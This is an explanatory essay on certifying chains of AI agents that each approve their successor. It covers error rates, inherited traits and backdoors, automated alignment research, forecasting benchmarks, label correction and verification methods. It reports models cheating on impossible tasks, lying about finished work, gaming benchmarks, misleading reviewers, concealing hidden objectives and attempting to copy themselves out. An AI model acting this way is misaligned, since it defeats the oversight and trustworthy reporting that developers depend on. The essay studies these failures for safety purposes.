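To keep the total chance of a wrong approval over ten steps under the developer's 1% limit, the chance at each step would have to be about 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 approvals in which people looked for a mistake and found none, but a ten-step chain contains only ten approvals.

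Now add an outside check on every new system before it does any work. The check catches an unsound system half the time, and when it does, the developer goes back to a sound system and continues from there. Write u_n for the chance that the system in use after step n is unsound and nobody knows. Then

u_(n+1) = 0.5 × [u_n + 0.02 × (1 − u_n)]

The next system can be unsound because its predecessor was already unsound or because a sound predecessor made a mistake. The bracket adds the chances of these two cases, and the check then halves the total. The chance of an unsound system rises from 1% after one step to 1.5% after two, and settles at 0.01/0.51, just under 2%. A mediocre check can hold the risk down because an unsound chain has to pass it again at every step.

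This result depends on generous assumptions. If each system is checked only after it has finished its work, 3.9% of the systems doing that work are unsound. If the check catches one unsound system in ten, instead of one in two, the share settles at 15%. The developer also has to know which earlier system was sound. In the long run, half of the systems that the check catches had an unsound predecessor, so going back to the previous system would often not be enough.

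The most important assumption is that the check gets a fresh chance each time. Suppose instead that it always catches half of the possible faults and never catches the other half, perhaps because the outside testers and the agents share a blind spot. In a trial on newly unsound systems, this check would also catch 50%. Over a long chain, it performs very differently:

| Outside check | Unsound after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
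|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Catches any unsound system half the time, afresh at each step | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Always catches half of the faults, never the other half | 1% | 10% | 39% |

After one step, the two checks have the same record. To tell them apart, a developer would have to run the check repeatedly on systems with known faults and see whether it keeps missing the same faults.

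Correlation between the approvals themselves has the opposite effect. If all ten approvals rest on one assumption that has a 2% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong, then 2% of chains fail and the rest never do. Whether correlated errors help or hurt therefore depends on which errors are correlated. Correlation helps if a mistake shared by the approvals would have shown up at the start, and it hurts if the approver and the outside check make the same mistake.

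The outside check must also happen at every step. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously inside AI companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because capabilities change quickly. An evaluator who visited once a year could miss several generations of successors.

### Wrong assessments from honest agents

The 2% is an invented figure, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the real one to be higher and to grow. They focus on unintentional errors that nobody notices. They set aside the possibility that Agent 0 is secretly scheming and sabotages the research, and the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case people at least know that they have failed.

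They distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. On a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, experts can agree on whether the result is right. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for most people to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train agents on these flawed judgements, the agents learn the flaws, and the same people then review the agents' work.

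Two tasks of this type matter most. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous agent to see what it does, so they test something else, such as honesty on a set of questions or the behaviour of a weaker model, and judge how much the results reveal about the agent. They also have to combine many results whose errors may overlap. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, Agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour.

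An assumption can also be true for several generations and then become false. Suppose ten papers assume that agents cannot manipulate their own training, and this is true up to Agent 5. The papers may have been right about every agent so far, but if Agent 6 learns to manipulate its training, all ten arguments fail at once, and this could not have been predicted from the chain's good record. More generally, the chance of a wrong approval need not stay at 2%. If it rises by half a percentage point per step, reaching 6.5% at the tenth, 35% of unchecked chains will have failed by then.

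Science usually recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such recovery, because the first clear evidence against an assessment might be a catastrophe.

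This argument is convincing for faults that stay hidden until they do severe harm, but less so for faults that appear early in a mild form, and current models have many of those. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI agents produce false results under pressure. People can catch those results when they know the task is impossible, but they have no known answer against which to check an agent's judgement about its successor.

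Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones might help, but someone still has to combine the answers and allow for how their errors overlap. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. That would give developers a measured rate for planted errors to use in place of the invented 2%, but errors that nobody planted could be harder to find.

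### Traits that pass from model to model

An agent that helps to train its successor can also pass on its own faults. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported experiments on what they called subliminal learning, which were later published in *Nature* (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the teacher's output, filtered to contain only numbers. The student often developed a preference for owls too.

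The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones, which is likely in a chain that one company builds. Researchers dispute its cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole network, because the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network. Another group also found the effect reliably only with such add-ons, but took this as a clue to how it works.

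Filtering training data by its meaning doesn't reliably stop a teacher model from passing its traits to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from simple preferences to learned capabilities and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

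For certification, the most worrying way a predecessor could influence its successor is by grading its answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model score a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the judge's traits passed to the student through the scores. A predecessor could therefore shape its successor without writing any of the training data.

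Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trait that no teacher has passed on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the weight that training gives each answer. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a round of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The flattering share rises to 55%. If every round favored flattering answers by the same ratio, the share would reach 88% after ten rounds, even though the reward was for something else that correlated with flattery. Good traits can also spread this way, which may explain why the rate of reward hacking fell in the self-rewriting agent.

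The outcome over many generations depends on where each generation starts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the same small model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 56%, and the tenth generation in 21%. The unmodified model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

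Vo and colleagues then removed the model's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training. The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but a probe of its internal activity still found the trait on every question. When they took the internal difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original, that model began to mention owls even without the prompt. A developer who had tested the students only without the prompt would have passed them. The experiment covered three chains with one harmless trait, and the researchers chose two of the chains because those chains' teachers produced a lot of usable data, so the percentages are weak evidence about other chains.

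Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits, including flattery and misalignment. When they restarted from the original model each time, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one set of 270 runs on generated documents, a trait grew in only 12, and growth usually came with a loss of coherence. But when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, some traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. A developer can therefore lower this risk by building each successor from the original base model, though that doesn't help with a fault in the base itself.

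Inheritance can also correct faults in a chain. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned teachers made their students only partly misaligned, while aligned teachers brought misaligned students back almost to the level of the original model. This may be because the models had already received extensive safety training. The assumption in the arithmetic above, that an unsound system never has a sound successor, looks too pessimistic for faults of this kind. It may still be right for a mistaken belief about which agents are safe, because each generation would apply that belief when choosing and grading the next.

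### Automated researchers on faults people can measure

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing whether agents can do the work a chain requires. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open-weight model.

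Each copy read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

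Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third scored zero overall, while one that closed 40% on all three scored 40%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

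For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

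Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance. In 10 it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported method. However, Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook. Rerunning the work might not expose it either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three such projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failures.

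The results are credible mainly because of how they were graded. People selected and validated the benchmarks beforehand, and the operating system kept the hidden data out of the agents' reach. Some benchmarks use fixed scoring rules, so their scores would pass the deletion test even for someone who distrusted Opus 4.8. Others use a language model as judge, so the developer would have to ask which model and what it tends to miss. The study doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because it deliberately avoids the hard-to-judge tasks that worry them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

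One experiment in the study resembles a step in a chain. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This supports the hope about small gaps in capability, but the 65% comes from the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. Sonnet 5 also did not certify the successor it trained, since a separate test measured the result. The chain scheme would eventually need a model in Sonnet 5's position to help decide what that test should be.

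Chen and colleagues see a similar gap, because agents cannot improve their score on a fault that no benchmark measures. They suggest training a model to forecast the faults of generation N+1 from what people knew at generation N. People could check the forecaster against the known faults of past generations before relying on it.

### A predictor as the first link

A Scientist AI is well suited to forecasting the next generation's faults, and using one as Agent 0 would address the failure that Bowkis and colleagues set aside. If LawZero's assumptions hold, the predictor has no goal that sabotage would serve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people wrongly clear an ordinary agent as Agent 0, and that hidden scheming accounts for four of those five percentage points. With no outside checks, 22% of chains fail within ten steps. Replacing that agent with a predictor that cannot scheme lowers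 the figure to 19%. The improvement is small because the later links are still agents, and each can make an honest mistake about the next.

The developer would gain more by having the predictor assess all ten agents itself. An unsound agent would then have no part in approving the next, so at the tenth step the chance of an unsound agent would be 2% instead of 18%. There would still be an 18% chance that at least one of the ten was unsound, if the predictor's mistakes were independent. They might not be, since one gap in its data could make it miss the same hazard in all ten.

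Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be concentrated where reviewers are weakest, because developers train agents for human approval. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward approval, so a Scientist AI's mistakes should be less concentrated there. The AI could still make mistakes that no person would think to look for, or offer arguments that people can't follow.

If the developer keeps one predictor for the whole series, the agents improve while the predictor stays the same, so the chain loses the small gaps that made it attractive. If the developer trains a better predictor to keep pace, that predictor is also a successor and inherits any false records that an earlier version put in its training data. To find those records, people would have to compare a random sample of the data with the original documents. The new predictor might also pick up hidden traits, but the experiments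 on inherited traits all used ordinary language models, so they don't establish that a Scientist AI would do so.

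## Checking the predictor against outcomes and answers it did not supply

A developer can test the predictor on questions whose answers come from another source, such as the Montreal rain gauge for questions about rain. For questions closer to agents, the developer can use events that happen after the training data ends, experiments that nobody has run yet, and models in which people have planted a fault. Each test needs its own precautions to serve as an independent check.

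### Forecasts of future events

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, shows how to test an AI forecaster on questions and answers it did not supply. A program generates some of the questions from public data series, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to ForecastBench (2025), a presentation of the method, the organisers release the questions at the start of a day and collect the forecasts by the end of it, before the outcomes exist, so no AI system can look them up.

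In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with current systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work.

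Contests with up-to-date human forecasts also show a small gap between humans and AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time.

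A good score may still be weak evidence of the forecaster's own judgement. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. A predictor that copies prices will do well where traders have already forecast well, but there is no market price for the harm a new agent will do. A developer should therefore withhold the prices, or count only the predictor's improvement on them.

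The choice of questions matters as much as the grading. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic says that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future. In a test, people or a program they wrote beforehand should choose the questions instead, and the predictor should have to answer all of them. Sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known prevents them from influencing those outcomes.

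Companies also replay old questions, giving a bot only the information available at the time. This is faster than waiting for new outcomes, but the evidence is weaker because later information can leak in, and developers can keep adjusting the bot until it does well on those particular questions.

The most useful questions for certification would be about agents. For example, people could ask the predictor how many of next month's 500 new agents will write to a folder they were told not to use, then check its answer against the file system's logs.

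### Experiments nobody has run

Experiments let people create an outcome instead of waiting for one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research that was completed after their training data ended, because experts already know the answers. Experiments that nobody has run are a stricter test, since there is no result that could have leaked into the training data. In either case, researchers should include experiments that failed. If most test cases are published successes, a predictor can score well by always forecasting that the method works.

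Experiments also help with a problem in the developer's original query. The developer asked for the probability of severe harm given that "we deploy this design for a year". But developers usually deploy designs that have passed other tests, so deployment is itself evidence that the design is safe.

Suppose that half of all designs have a flaw that gives them a 4% chance of causing severe harm, and the rest are harmless. The developer's other tests stop nine out of ten flawed designs. About 9% of deployed designs are then flawed, so an accurate predictor that knows only that a design was deployed will put its risk of severe harm at 0.36%. If the developer skips the other tests because this is under the 1% limit, the risk rises to 2%. The predictor's estimate was correct only on the assumption that the developer would run those tests.

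The developer needs to know what deployment would cause, not what usually accompanies it. One solution is to choose designs by coin toss to run for a simulated year on isolated machines, and have the predictor forecast the results. The toss doesn't depend on anything about the designs, so a design's selection is not evidence that it is safe.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying something similar with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they can load a saved game, change only one thing, and replay it many times to see the effect of the change. They can then compare that effect with an AI's forecast.

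To keep such a test independent of the predictor, people have to choose the experiments, decide beforehand how to measure the results, and run the experiments with code that the predictor didn't write.

### Planted faults

People who deliberately put a fault into a model know what the predictor should find. In 2025, Anthropic tried this with human investigators (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

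A single game gives only one result. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. A predictor could take the investigators' place in tests like these, but it could also fail them, as Anthropic's automated evaluations did with Hacker-Opus.

The people who plant the faults should not ask the predictor for ideas, because it may suggest only faults it can recognise. They should include models with no planted fault, so a predictor can't succeed by calling every model faulty. They have to keep the answers secret and grade the predictor's reports themselves. Once they publish a game, later predictors may learn its answers from their training data.

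People can also plant faults in copies of the predictor. For example, they could remove from the training data every record of agents leaving each other messages, then ask the resulting predictor about a design that lets agents do this. It would probably make an honest error. They could then check whether the developer's other tests expose the error, and measure how often a predictor with this fault still answers that it is reliable. The measured frequency would replace the invented 90% in the earlier calculation.

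The results apply only to faults like the planted ones. People can only plant hidden objectives they know how to create, and a fault that arises in ordinary training may look quite different.

### Correcting many grades with a few labels

People can't read every record of an agent's behaviour, but they can use a small sample to correct the predictor's grades for the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Let f be the predictor's grade for a record, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let Y be the grade people give. There are N records that only the predictor has graded and n that people have graded too. Then

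corrected rate = average of f over the N records − average of (f − Y) over the n records

The second average measures how far the predictor's grades are from people's. Subtracting it removes the predictor's bias, whatever caused the bias.

Suppose the predictor calls 2% of 10,000 agent records harmful. People label another 400, drawn at random from the same source, and compare their labels with the predictor's grades:

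| | People say harmful | People say harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor says harmful | 6 | 2 |
| Predictor says harmless | 8 | 384 |

The predictor missed 8 harmful records and raised 2 false alarms, so the average of f − Y is (2 − 8)/400, or −1.5%. The corrected rate is 2% + 1.5% = 3.5%. The 95% interval is

3.5% ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of f − Y, about 0.0248, and V₂ is the variance of f, 0.0196. The margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.9% to 5.1%. Even its lower end is above the developer's 1% limit, and the predictor's uncorrected 2% is close to that end.

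The result passes the deletion test because the method makes no assumption about how good the predictor is. But the labelled and unlabelled records must come from the same distribution, and the predictor must not have trained on the labels. Someone also has to draw the sample at random after the predictor has fixed its grades. If the predictor chose the 400 records, it could choose easy ones, and the correction would be near zero.

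If the developer only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit, another option is to adjust the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate how often a judge detects real failures and how often it raises false alarms, then calculates

adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × original limit

The predictor in the earlier example recognised only 2 of 40 harmful runs, a detection rate of 5%. If it raises no false alarms, a 1% limit on real harm becomes a 0.05% limit on the harm it reports. It reported 0.1%, which is a tenth of the original limit but twice the adjusted one. The detection rate is uncertain because it was measured on only 40 harmful runs found by people, and the test has to allow for that.

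### How many labels the predictor can save

In the worked example, people found 14 harmful records among the 400. Those labels alone gave an estimate of 3.5%, with an interval of about 1.7% to 5.3%. Adding the predictor's grades for 10,000 more records narrowed the interval only slightly, about as much as another 130 human labels would have.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such savings have a limit. If a judge is no better than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many records the judge grades. The result holds under these conditions:

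- Every true score is either 1 or 0, such as safe or unsafe, and so is every score from the judge.
- People label records drawn uniformly at random.
- The correction method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge's scores match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself succeeds.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge whose scores have correlation ρ with the true scores can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Under the last condition, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

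For example, suppose an agent behaves safely in 95% of records, and the predictor is right about 95% of them. In the best case, the predictor flags all of the harmful 5% and wrongly flags another 5%. Half of its warnings are then wrong, and only people can tell which half. Here ρ² is about 0.47, so 400 labels combined with the predictor's grades give as precise an estimate as 760 labels alone. In the worst case, the predictor calls every record harmless. It is still right 95% of the time, but its grades don't reduce the number of labels needed.

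When harm is rare, high agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a grader is useful. In the worked example, the predictor agreed with people on 97.5% of the 400 records, slightly more than the 96.5% on which the agent was safe, so the last condition doesn't quite hold. Even so, with the best possible weighting of the predictor's grades, the 400 labels would be only about as informative as 570 labels without the grades.

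Dorner and colleagues tested language models as judges on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of chatbot answers. Using a judge more than halved the number of ground-truth labels needed only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A judge can do better if checking a task is much easier than doing it. In an extension of the theorem, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of 20 if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it judges. But a predictor that has to assess ever more capable agents is likely to lose that advantage unless it improves too.

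The developer also needs new labels for each successor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that assumptions used to correct a judge's scores for one model may not hold for another. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case with yes-or-no questions, where several models answer correctly whenever the judge does and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge ranks these models in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks their correct answers to those questions as mistakes.

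A chain of ten agents would need 4,000 labels, or 400 per agent. If a person takes 15 minutes per record and earns $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, the labels would cost $150,000. A large AI company could afford this, but finding people who can label the records correctly would be harder.

### Rare harms and wrong labels

The earlier bound of 0.3% from 1,000 clean runs follows a general rule. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

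To support the predictor's estimate of 0.1%, a developer would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A safe design might not pass, because even with a true rate of 0.05%, half the figure being tested, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through them all without a failure. After one failure, the developer would need about 4,700 trials in total to show the same bound. The trials also have to be independent, so running the same scenario 3,000 times with trivial changes would not count.

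A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem, because mistakes about rare events barely affect the scores. If a predictor says 0.1% when the true probability is 3%, the error adds only about 0.0008 to its expected Brier penalty per question. That error would make little difference to its place on a leaderboard, but it could determine whether a dangerous agent is allowed to run.

Nobody can run 3,000 real deployments to see how many end in catastrophe, but people can count milder events, such as attempts by an agent to copy itself to an outside server. Suppose 30 out of 3,000 simulated years, or 1%, include such an attempt. If one attempt in ten would lead to severe harm, the risk is 0.1%, but if half would, it is 0.5%. The trials don't measure that fraction, and if the developer asks the predictor for it, the risk estimate again depends on the predictor's own answer.

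People's labels can also be wrong. Prediction-powered inference corrects the predictor's grades towards those labels, so it reproduces any mistakes in them. If people had recognised only half of the harmful records in the worked example, the true number would be 28 out of 400, or 7%, which is outside the interval. Labelling more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Some of the predictor's "false alarms" might be real harms that people had missed.

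Bowkis and colleagues propose studying this with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts could label the records, and researchers could then use the experts' answers to measure how often the labels are wrong and whether AI help improves them. The results would not establish what happens when no expert can judge an agent's work.

### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

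A predictor might do very well on questions that people can check and still be wrong about the candidate. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Good human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

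Experts disagree about what caused the underestimates. Some see them as one large mistake that affected many related questions, in which case the errors may not continue. Others think forecasters' usual method, starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. The developer's question about the candidate is both conditional and about AI, so a good record on elections and interest rates is limited evidence that the predictor will answer it well.

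Connecting the two kinds of question takes a further argument, perhaps that the predictor answers both by the same method and that this method works equally well whether or not people can check the result. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar hope for AI researchers, that training on tasks people can judge will carry over to tasks they can't. They point out that nobody can measure this directly, because that would require correct answers to the uncheckable questions. They see two ways forward: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when skill carries over, or better methods of judging the hard tasks.

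LawZero's theory gives one reason to trust the predictor where people can't check its answers, which is that consequence-invariant training doesn't reward it for being accurate only where they can. This reason depends on how the predictor was trained rather than on its answers, but it requires the theorem's assumptions to hold and doesn't rule out honest mistakes.

People could test for honest error with questions whose answers they now know. They could train several predictors on data that stops at an earlier date, then score them on questions that people could have checked at the time and on questions about hazards that appeared only later, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. If scores on the checkable questions predicted scores on the later hazards, across many predictors and hazards, the developer would have outside evidence that a good record carries over to questions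 people can't yet check. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar ideal test for long-range forecasts, which would remove an AI's knowledge of modern events before asking it to forecast.

This evidence doesn't rely on the predictor if people choose the hazards and grade the answers. But someone still has to judge whether the candidate's hazards are similar enough to the ones in the test. Engineers can judge this for an agent they understand, but if nobody understands the agent, the developer may be tempted to ask the predictor. The argument would then depend on the same kind of answer it was supposed to justify.

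## Proofs and checks that do not rely on trusting the predictor

People can check some answers without waiting for an outcome or knowing anything about the source. If the predictor claims that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers and offers 83 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying them, even if the predictor is prone to lying.

### Freivalds's test

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking can be much cheaper than doing the work, even when an answer comes with no supporting argument. His example was multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the predictor reports that A × B = C, where a semicolon starts a new row:

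A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry of C should be 50. To look for errors, a checker tosses a coin for each column of C and writes the results as a list, r, of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. Here are the four possible tosses for this wrong C:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
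|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

A wrong product passes a round at most half the time, however large the matrices are. Once the checker has made every toss except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that last toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, in that entry's row, by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 rounds with fresh tosses is at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

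Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the standard method takes a billion individual multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million.

In the odds rule for self-reports, b was the chance that an untrustworthy predictor would still give its assurance, and the 90% figure was invented. Here b is the chance that a wrong C passes all 20 rounds, which can be calculated and is under one in a million. Someone who gave C only one chance in 1,000 of being right should be about 99.9% confident after it passes. But the checker must toss the coins itself, after it has received C. A source that knew r would be (1, 0) could put all its errors in the second column, where the check would miss them.

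### Checkers that question the program

Freivalds's checker does not query the source again after receiving C. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, studied checkers that run the suspect program again on other inputs and use the results to judge its original answer. This can work even though the evidence comes from the program being checked.

Such a checker must almost always accept the program's answer if the program is right on every input, and must almost always report a fault if that answer is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs. The guarantee covers only that one answer, whereas formal verification, according to a grant abstract on Grantome, establishes before a program runs that it is correct on all inputs.

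One example uses networks of dots joined by lines. Two networks are equivalent if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other, which can be hard to tell for large networks. Suppose the program answers that networks G and H are not equivalent. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, relabels its dots at random, and has the program determine whether the result is equivalent to G. If G and H are not equivalent, a correct program will answer yes when the coin chose G and no when it chose H. If they are equivalent, the relabelled network looks the same whichever one it came from, so the program has a one in two chance of matching the coin. The chance that it matches 20 separate tosses is less than one in a million.

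If the program instead outputs that G and H are equivalent, the checker uses further queries to work out a relabelling, then tests the relabelling directly.

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, extend the idea to an opponent that can adapt each answer to the questions so far. Suppose a powerful machine claims to have evaluated a polynomial for all 1,048,576 ways of setting its 20 variables to 0 or 1, and to have added up the results. No variable has a power above 2, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near a million. The verifier can check the total like this:

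1. It asks for a formula in the first variable alone, with the other 19 summed out. The formula's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total, so a false total requires a false formula.
2. It picks a random number and works out the formula's value there. A false formula can agree with the true one in at most two places, so this value is almost certainly wrong.
3. The wrong value is a false claim about a sum over 19 variables, so the verifier repeats the process with the next variable.
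4. After 20 rounds, the machine is left with a false claim about one value of the original polynomial, which the verifier can calculate.

The chance that a false total goes undetected is at most 20 × 2 in a million, or 0.004%. In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this method to show that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any problem a machine can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

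All these checks depend on random choices that the source cannot foresee, and on a known mathematical structure that makes a false answer cause an error somewhere else. The developer can make random choices when asking about harm from a new agent, but nobody knows an equation that links the agent's harm in one deployment to its harm in another tightly enough for a false answer to cause an error people can calculate. The predictor's forecasts should obey the laws of probability, but false forecasts can also obey them perfectly.

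### Lean and its kernel

For statements without this kind of structure, the predictor can supply a formal proof. Lean, the system most mathematicians now use for this, passes every proof through a small core called the kernel, as HOL Light does. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the component that turns readable code into full proofs is untrusted by design. A proof can therefore come from any source, including an untrusted AI model.

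Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that using one computer to check another's work is circular. It answers that programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages, and that the kernel follows strict logical rules, while modern AI models are statistical.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much formal proofs can add. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Within a day it withdrew three of them, none of which had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the reason was a sign error.

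Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a figure of about a third. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries that the rest may contain serious errors.

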